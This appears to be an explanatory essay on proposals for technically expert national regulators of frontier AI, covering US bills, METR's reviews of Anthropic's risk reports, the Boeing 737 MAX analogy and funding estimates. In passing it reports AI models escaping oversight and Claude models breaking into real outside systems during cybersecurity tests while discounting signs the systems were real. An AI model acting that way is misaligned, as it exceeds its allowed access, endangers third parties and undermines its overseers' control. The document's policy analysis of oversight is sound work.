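# Calls for well-funded, technically expert national institutions to oversee frontier AI

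## What kind of institution is being proposed, and by whom?

"Frontier AI" means the few most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the past decade, a growing number of researchers, campaign groups and legislators have asked national governments to set up public bodies with the skill, money and legal power to oversee frontier AI. They agree much more on the general idea than on the details, which determine what a government could do about a dangerous model.

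Most proposals since 2021 are for a regulator whose staff would have the expertise to run an AI safety institute. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set binding rules, demand information and punish or stop violations. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to compel companies. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department that took that name in 2025. If a test showed that a model could break into hospital networks, an institute could warn the developer and the rest of government, while a regulator could forbid the release.

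### Early proposals

The first versions were milder. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, wrote against the view that AI policy of any kind was premature. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told the BBC that it was "much too early to think about regulation". Brundage and Bryson's complaint about the US government had two parts: too few officials understood AI, and those few sat in many different agencies. Their example was the Department of Transportation, which had to bring in NASA to help it investigate reports that Toyota cars were accelerating on their own. (The example cuts both ways. The government did have people who could examine a car's control system, only in another agency.)

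Brundage and Bryson suggested a Federal AI and Robotics Commission, broadening the Federal Robotics Commission that the legal scholar Ryan Calo had argued for in 2014 to coordinate robotics policy and build up federal expertise. The broader commission would have gathered some of the government's experts in one place and left others in the many agencies that need their own. It would also have clarified which agency was responsible for what, and coordinated studies of how AI might develop. Brundage and Bryson emphasized knowledge and coordination, and left the commission's exact responsibilities open.

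In December 2021 the economist Anton Korinek published a blueprint at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, for an agency that could give orders. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief that later adopted the blueprint, lists four powers that Korinek wanted the agency to have:

- It would follow public developments in AI and define the threshold above which a system comes under its oversight, for instance by the computing power involved or the number of people affected.
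- It would require impact assessments, set reporting duties for advanced AI companies and audit the effects on people's rights and wellbeing. Auditors of a system for biomedical research, for example, would check whether it could help someone create a new pathogen.
- It would have enforcement authority, to act on the risks that the assessments uncover and to prevent abuse.
- It would publish general lessons from the assessments, so that consumers, workers and other developers know what to look out for and academics can study the trends.

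The first power matters more than it may seem, because Korinek would let the agency draw the line itself and redraw it as the technology changes. If a legislature fixes the line in a statute, it has to pass another statute to move it. The third power, "enforcement authority", is the vaguest of the four, at least in the brief's summary. It might mean the authority to impose a fine or a ban, and much of the later disagreement is about which.

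The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, took up the blueprint in a brief published in April 2023. Its open letter of 22 March had asked companies to pause experiments to scale up the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. By the time the brief appeared, the institute counted more than 20,000 signatories to the letter. The brief was addressed to governments, which could act whether or not the companies paused.

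The third of the brief's seven recommendations called for capable national AI agencies. The Future of Life Institute argued that an agency consolidates expertise and makes a patchwork of rules less likely. It adopted Korinek's four powers and added a duty to require records of AI safety incidents, such as when facial recognition leads police to arrest an innocent person. It also favored eventually creating a dedicated international body to coordinate the national agencies.

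Two of the brief's other recommendations, which the institute listed separately, also bear on the agency. Developers of general-purpose models, and of models that take large amounts of computing power to train, would need a certificate from an accredited third-party auditor before deployment. Companies would get access to large amounts of specialised computing power only after completing a risk assessment. The 2023 package therefore already had private auditors doing the checking under rules the state would make compulsory. Two of the three bills now under consideration in Washington divide the work in much the same way.

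### The 2024 plan in *Science*

The fullest statement of the proposal came in May 2024 from 25 researchers, including the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the Chinese governance scholar Lan Xue. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024), called for national institutions with strong technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly, because inflexible laws soon go out of date in such a fast-moving field. To handle technically demanding risk assessments, these institutions would need far more funding and talent than almost any policy plan of the time would have given them. They would also need the capacity to facilitate international agreements and partnerships, as a check on races between countries.

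Bengio and colleagues wanted the same institutions to focus on frontier AI, meaning the few most powerful systems, which developers train on billion-dollar supercomputers. The institutions should leave small, predictable models largely alone, and spare low-risk uses and academic research undue bureaucracy. This restriction makes the rest of the plan more practical, because an agency can more easily be small and very expert if it watches a handful of companies than if it has to inspect every chatbot on the market.

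Many of the plan's powers would let governments see what developers are doing. Regulators would require whistleblower protections, incident reports, and registration of key information about frontier systems and their data sets throughout the systems' life cycle. They would also monitor model development and the use of supercomputers. Developers would have to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. The auditors would get "white-box" access, meaning they could examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers, and they could fine-tune it, or train it further, to bring out abilities it does not show by default. They would check whether it could, for example, self-replicate, break into computer systems or put pandemic pathogens within wide reach. Bengio and colleagues thought it was not enough for companies to report the results of voluntary or loosely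 specified tests shortly before release.

A government would act on the information by setting risk thresholds, running its own evaluations and holding developers liable if their safety claims later prove false. Developers would carry the burden of proof and meet it with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within set limits. For exceptionally capable future systems, Bengio and colleagues asked governments to be ready to license development, and to halt development and deployment when worrying capabilities appear. Governments should also be ready to restrict a system's autonomy in key social roles, control who can use it, and require security strong enough to keep out state hackers. Such measures would last until adequate protections existed. Licensing is thus a power that governments should prepare at once but need not apply to every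 frontier model straight away.

The stricter rules would take effect automatically if AI advanced rapidly enough to reach certain capability milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. Part of the appeal is that legislators who disagree about how fast AI will advance can vote for the same law, because sceptics expect the stricter rules never to apply.

Bengio and colleagues named no specific milestones, and they conceded that the tests of 2024 could sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but could not reliably rule one out. A trigger that depends on such tests can fail to go off. They therefore wanted large safety margins whenever a decision assumed that a model had not crossed a capability threshold, and better tests so that the margins could shrink. They also asked the big companies for "if-then" commitments to cover the period before regulation was complete. Each company would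 commit to specific safety measures if it found specific dangerous capabilities in its systems. Regulators could then draw on the best of these commitments when writing standards for everyone.

Bengio and colleagues refer variously to institutions, regulators and governments. They do not say whether one agency should hold all these powers or which ones private auditors could exercise, and anyone drafting a statute would have to decide both.

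### The bills in Congress

Two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, developed the FRONTIER Act from a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. They introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues, for a total of three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later substantial modifications. Computing power is used as a proxy for capability. The Future of Life Institute had argued in 2023 that the two largely go together and that computing power is relatively easy to measure.

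That first version already included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to a commentary in Policy Gradients. It would also have overridden new state laws on third-party audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures for frontier models.

Pressure for something stronger grew after a summer of incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight. On 16 September the Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups sent the Senate a letter asking for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, and for mandatory, independent audits. They did not specify an agency. A week later Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*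 (2026).

By contrast, a draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, would let evaluators certify themselves and require the Commerce Department to win a court order before blocking a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, attributed the draft to Anthropic's desire to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. The article also reported a complaint from Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

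The three main bills of early December took shape within about two weeks. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act the same day, and a discussion draft followed at the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December. Targeted News Service carried both Trahan's and Schiff's announcements.

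Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each bill would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and that none would override stronger state laws. Two of the bills rely on independent verification organisations, which are government-approved private bodies that check a developer's models or safety practices. The table follows Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

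| Bill | Who tests the models | Approval before release | Power to block a model | When the powers begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No licence | Yes | No date given |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | No licence, but models must meet government standards | Yes | Emergency halting orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
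| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Licence required | Yes | No date given |

A licence and a power to block have opposite effects when the regulator is overworked. Under MONITOR, a developer has to wait for approval, so an overworked regulator delays the release. If the regulator has only a power to block, the developer can go ahead unless an official steps in, so an overworked regulator lets the model out. MONITOR comes closest to what Bengio and colleagues wanted, which was for developers to carry the burden of proof, although they reserved licensing for exceptionally capable systems. Hashim and colleagues add that MONITOR would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does.

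FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. It contains no binding federal safety standards, so an official who wanted to stop a model would have to argue that this particular model was too dangerous, with no federal rule to measure it against. Trahan strengthened the bill in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that the revision makes federal law a minimum that states can exceed and adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor on its own.

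SAFE would require the most from government staff. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, because a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it to customers. Under the other two bills, private bodies would do the testing, and the regulator's staff would mainly judge their findings. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, also promised compulsory incident reporting, civil penalties for violations, and an emergency authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The discussion draft adds liability for developers when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

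SAFE's most novel power is over the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to build them, and to keep a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this power as sufficient to ban fully automated AI research. Its aim is similar to that of the capability milestones in the *Science* plan, but officials would decide when to impose a limit, whereas Bengio and colleagues wanted the strict rules to take effect automatically. Hashim, who openly wants strong legislation, rates SAFE the strongest of the three bills.

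He also calls timing the act's biggest problem. If a president signed it in January 2027, most of it would not apply until the summer of 2028, and until then the government would have little beyond the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders. That gap is long for a bill whose sponsors cite incidents that have already happened, though some delay is hard to avoid when a regulator must first write its rules and hire evaluators.

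All three bills face an earlier deadline, because any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress, which the Democrats will control. So far only SAFE has a Republican sponsor.

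## Does overseeing frontier AI require an expert public body?

The argument for an expert regulator has four steps. AI changes faster than legislatures can write law, so somebody has to keep the rules up to date. Doing that well means judging how dangerous particular models are, which takes rare skills and access to systems and records that developers hold. Governments can't leave that judgment to developers, who have commercial reasons to play down the risks. People with these skills are expensive, so whoever employs them needs a generous budget.

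Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that someone skilled, independent and well funded should oversee frontier AI, and that could be a private body. The case for a public body also depends on the premise that the overseer will sometimes have to force a company to hand over evidence or hold back a model.

### Keeping the rules up to date

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave the public exposed. They add that the pace of development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern AI.

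Their own report shows how quickly a description can go out of date. In February 2026 they wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By June the testing group METR was considering whether a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, could automate research projects lasting several weeks, though it thought the model probably could not do so fully and reliably. The two judgments are about different things, but a law based on the first would have needed review within months.

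An agency can also be slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after signature, so speed is a reason to prefer an agency only if it can issue emergency orders or revise a threshold without starting the process over.

Companies can move faster than any government. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes that include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. But companies can loosen their rules just as quickly. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, had dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change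 as necessary flexibility. He may be right, but Anthropic did not need outside approval to make the change.

### What outside experts can and cannot check

METR, a non-profit, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's accounts of its own risks since 2025. Its reviews are the best available evidence on how much a reviewer's skill and access matter.

Anthropic argued for eight claims in the part of the August Risk Report on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Some are about what the models can do, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are about whether the models are misaligned, and others about whether Anthropic's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were.

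In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

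This is less reassuring than the conclusion suggests. If a model is safe because it isn't capable of great harm, that argument will no longer hold for a successor that is capable of it.

The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the published report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

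METR got much deeper access for its next project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that from August to late October METR saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up as significant but short of a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just below two times and said that more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

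In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. The group agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An overseer needs to know whether a company has crossed its own threshold, and METR could not settle this even with several months of privileged access.

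Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. It said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a real concern, especially for anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast. A regulator would have to keep some of the same secrets, but it could insist on seeing the evidence, and legislators could question the regulator in private about its conclusions.

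Access to a model isn't always enough to measure its capabilities. In its June evaluation of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper bound on its capabilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied heavily on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Legal powers would fix the access and the editing, but harder tests take skilled people and time, which is why the argument for a public body also includes funding.

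But outside scrutiny does catch mistakes. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

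Sometimes an outside body's request for documents is enough to bring a missed incident to light. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and it found three. It didn't discover that the search had missed some transcripts until it was assembling material for METR in August. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

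### Why developers might understate risk

The same break-ins illustrate the incentive problem. Calvin's complaints included a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents came from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later revised this account. In its own assessment, it judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had continued recklessly. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

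Anthropic doesn't simply hide bad news. It published the incidents, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its misalignment risk rating to reflect uncertainty, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Amodei also gave Calvin a list of safety measures that had cost the company money. The argument for a regulator requires only that a firm under commercial pressure tends to resolve doubtful points in its own favor, and that outsiders can't tell when it has.

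Doubtful points are especially hard to see inside a company. Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 check whether the draft Risk Report omitted or over-redacted anything, which took 24 minutes. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that AI companies had often not deployed safeguards on models in internal use. The public cannot check this, and a voluntary evaluator can check only what the company lets it see.

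### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a hard test of the proposal, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had the legal power and the engineers that campaigners want for AI. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

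US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, so the agency does not check every part of an airliner itself. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of these employees. The arrangement is attractive because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone in government.

Official inquiries found that important facts never reached the people who needed them. According to the House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS look like a minor addition, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount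 of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

The FAA was partly at fault. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Delegation works only if the regulator understands the system well enough to decide which checks to do itself.

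After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and did not ground it until three days after the second crash. This is evidence against the view that expertise and legal power are sufficient.

The problem of delegated checks carries over well to AI. Two of the three bills in Congress would give the testing to independent verification organisations, and the regulator would rely largely on their findings about the models. The testers would at least not be the developer's own employees, as Boeing's checkers were. Anthropic's leaked draft has a different weakness. It would let evaluators certify themselves, so nobody in government would have judged their competence beforehand.

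In other respects AI is harder to oversee than aircraft. The FAA had decades of crash investigations to draw on and established standards for how likely a dangerous failure is allowed to be. Nobody has equivalent standards for a model that may behave differently when it recognises a test. Certified aircraft also change slowly, whereas developers can retrain a model in weeks and use it internally before anyone outside knows it exists.

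### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Bengio and colleagues called for expert institutions in their *Science* plan, but thought it unclear whether governments could quickly build the expertise needed to evaluate AI reliably. This was one of their reasons for putting the burden of proof on developers through safety cases. A safety case identifies the hazards, describes the measures against them and makes claims that evidence could show to be false. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already write them, and AI developers are well placed to do so because they know their own systems best.

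Shifting the burden of proof reduces the government's work, because officials can refuse if the argument is unconvincing, without first having to discover and prove a danger. But somebody still has to recognise an unconvincing argument. Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases in form, and METR's objections to the February report show what reading one involves. METR criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions, and the missing scenario in the argument. A generalist official might have noticed the small sample, but the missing scenario is harder to spot because a reader has to know what should have been there.

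A body without expertise could not really judge a safety case. It could approve whatever looked thorough or refuse everything, and the public would learn little about the model either way. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to employ experts and outside auditors to assess the cases. Safety cases reduce the number of experts a government needs, perhaps by a lot, because reviewing an argument takes fewer people than building all the evidence for it.

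The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing and verifying AI safety is premature, because the science of losing control of AI is so young. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. They report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks standards can't develop while everyone relies on opaque judgments, and she wants the evidence made public.

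If she is right, a regulator that applied the burden of proof strictly might have to refuse every sufficiently capable model, however careful its developer. Some supporters would welcome that, while others would see it as a ban that no legislature had voted for. The acceptable level of risk is therefore a political choice, which experts can inform but should not make alone.

### Private verification, lighter rules and resilience

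Many people who accept the need for outside experts would rather the government didn't employ them. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh set out this view in detail in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They propose a federal clearinghouse, funded by fees that companies opt into, to accredit private auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. At present companies test their own models or choose who tests them. If the clearinghouse assigned auditors, they could not win business by being lenient, which Charlie Bullock worried they could do under Anthropic's draft bill.

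Garcia and Siegel Singh's plan could reduce the number of government experts needed, but the clearinghouse would still be a public body that needs experts to tell good auditors from bad ones. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened during tests built by the same outside partner, so evaluators can be involved in serious errors too. A company that expects a bad result also has little reason to opt in.

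METR's work with Anthropic is an example of private verification without legal backing. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, and it has no veto over their risk analysis, according to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), an editor at the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Amodei had compared such embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too small for the job, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies (as METR itself discloses), and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants.

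That last objection is the strongest. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic more than once, so it is plainly not a mouthpiece, but unlike bank supervisors, it needs the company's permission for access. A statute could give private evaluators guaranteed access and a public body to report to, but that would be the mixed system in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favors lighter rules. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who wants to regulate AI lightly, and sees room for a law that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. The veto matters more to what Congress can pass than to which rules would work. But heavy rules written too early can do harm, as the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges,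 and a disclosure law would be easier to correct than a licensing regime. A disclosure law would also need competent readers, since METR's reviews suggest that published risk reports need expert interpretation.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put less emphasis on the frontier companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. On this view, a government might do more good by reforming institutions across society than by scrutinising three or four developers. Expertise would then have to spread more widely, for instance to the regulators of hospitals and power companies. This recalls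 Brundage and Bryson's worry about officials who could not understand the technology.

Better-defended systems would also have helped in the incidents of 2026, when models broke into real systems. But defenders need to know what threats to expect, and the earliest evidence is inside the AI companies. A small body with access to unreleased models could warn defenders, so resilience and frontier oversight compete for money more than they conflict in principle.

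### Capture and political interference

A regulator with all the expertise it needs can still fall into regulatory capture, serving the industry it oversees instead of the public. Frontier AI looks unusually exposed to this because the companies are few and very rich, and many of the people able to evaluate their models have worked for them, hope to, or work closely with their staff. These ties mean that hiring more experts could make the problem worse.

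A regulator without expertise is also open to industry influence, however. The FAA deferred to Boeing partly because it did not know enough about MCAS to argue. An official who can't run a test has to accept the company's explanation of it, even without a bribe or job offer. In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with a law that addressed both the FAA's lack of knowledge and industry influence. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA a say over which of their employees could act on its behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees.

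Politicians can pressure a regulator too. A president who controls the power to block models could punish a company for its politics or approve a friend's product, and the White House already influences how the existing US testing centre works. The traditional safeguard is an independent commission whose members the president can't dismiss at will. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that the Supreme Court has weakened this safeguard, citing *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' habit of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and *Slaughter*, which arose from the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. They conclude that neutral technical oversight by federal agencies will erode, and that private auditors should therefore do more of it. But their clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a president who could pressure a regulator could presumably pressure whoever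 accredits the auditors.

Guarding against political abuse can increase the risk of industry influence, and vice versa. Requiring a court order before every block on a model, as Anthropic's draft does, would restrain a vindictive president, but it would also give a well-funded company time to fight while its model stays in use. Close control by elected officials makes it harder for industry to capture the regulator but easier for officials to do political favors.

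Some design features help against both. Published standards, which FRONTIER lacks, help outsiders notice when an official is playing favorites. Written reasons for each decision, published with as few redactions as security allows, would let outside researchers check the regulator's work. The automatic triggers in the *Science* plan go further, because neither the company nor the president has a say in when the stricter rules begin. Somebody still has to run the test that decides whether a model has reached the milestone, and that person could be a target for lobbying. All three bills let states keep stronger laws, so a captured federal regulator would not be the only one with a say.

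## How much money and staff would it need?

The founding documents call for generous funding but don't name a sum. The well-known one-third figure in Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper is the share of AI research budgets that they wanted big companies and public funders to spend on making AI safe and ethical, so it doesn't indicate what a regulator should cost. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 brief listed powers for its proposed agencies but didn't include a budget.

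The institute's later papers focus more on where an agency would sit than on what it would cost. The Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), a reply to an AI policy roadmap from a group of senators, recommends a central federal authority. It would start inside the Commerce or Energy Department and become independent later, as the government's cybersecurity agency did. Van Beek (2025), in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, asked the Trump administration for general AI expertise inside government and perhaps an office in the National Security Council, again without estimating the cost.

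In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that if AI may transform society within a decade or so, virtually anything a government can do to improve the odds of a good outcome is worth the cost. That is a fair argument against being stingy, but it doesn't help a budget committee choose between $20 million and $200 million. Extra money also does little good if an agency can't hire fast enough to use it.

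### What Congress has offered

In US law, an authorisation permits a programme and may set a funding ceiling, but the money comes from a separate appropriation. Congress could therefore authorise $100 million for an AI regulator and then appropriate $10 million. The Commerce Department gets its money through an annual act that also covers the Justice Department and the science agencies (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, 2026).

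The existing testing centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Congress required CAISSI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. CAISSI's share was about half a percent of NIST's $1.85 billion in funding.

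The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the centre a basis in statute and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The centre would test American and foreign frontier models, make voluntary agreements with developers, and support voluntary standards. The bill gives it no power to regulate, and bars government at any level from regulating an activity by using information that a company has handed over about it. The $20 million a year would therefore fund an AI safety institute, and a regulator would cost more.

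The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called its funding "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, because the centre would have too many responsibilities for the lower sum. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, would have voted for the $100 million.

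The House Science Committee also expanded the centre's duties, adopting amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking how far AI is automating AI research. The authorisation stayed at $20 million.

At a hearing in July, Obernolte was firmer, saying the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that it could use more resources but did not endorse a figure. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI's request is weak evidence of what a regulator would need, because a company can want a better-funded testing centre and still prefer that it have no power over releases.

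CAISSI's allocation was still $10 million in November. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills for fiscal 2027 on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The bill that funds NIST would give the institute as a whole $1.1 billion, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which lists no separate sum for CAISSI.

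### What the money would buy

Suppose one specialist costs the government $400,000 a year in pay and benefits. Then $10 million a year would pay for 25 specialists, $20 million for 50 and $100 million for 250, if the agency spent nothing on computers, offices or outside contractors.

No real testing agency could work that way, and the best available estimate of the full cost is much higher. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the centre into a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Matching the low running budget to the low headcount and the high to the high gives roughly $840,000 to $1 million a year per technical employee, including computing, security and support staff.

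| Annual budget | Specialists at $400,000 each, staff costs only | Technical staff at the CAISI+ ratio, all running costs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (fiscal 2026) | 25 | 10–12 |
| $20 million (House bill) | 50 | 19–24 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's amendment) | 250 | 97–119 |

Much of the set-up effort would go into a secure computing facility. Some tests require the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model. Holding a copy of them makes an agency a target for foreign spies, and running tests that involve nuclear secrets makes it a bigger target. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants a core facility with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attack by a hostile state. The cluster could be small, perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the many thousands that developers use for training. Less sensitive tests could run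 on computers at the Energy Department's laboratories.

Even the lowest set-up estimate, $155 million, is more than the $120 million that the House bill would authorise over six years. Without a secure facility, the centre would have to skip its most sensitive tests or run them on a developer's own machines, which is workable but leaves the developer in control of the equipment.

The estimate is rough. Its author wrote the memo during a six-month, part-time policy fellowship, using figures from mid-2025, and the top of each range is about twice the bottom. AI agents now work on much longer tasks than they did then, and long tasks take more time and computing to test. Obernolte's $100 million falls inside the range, but he offered it as a judgement, not a costed plan. The estimate still shows that $20 million would be very tight for the duties in the House bill.

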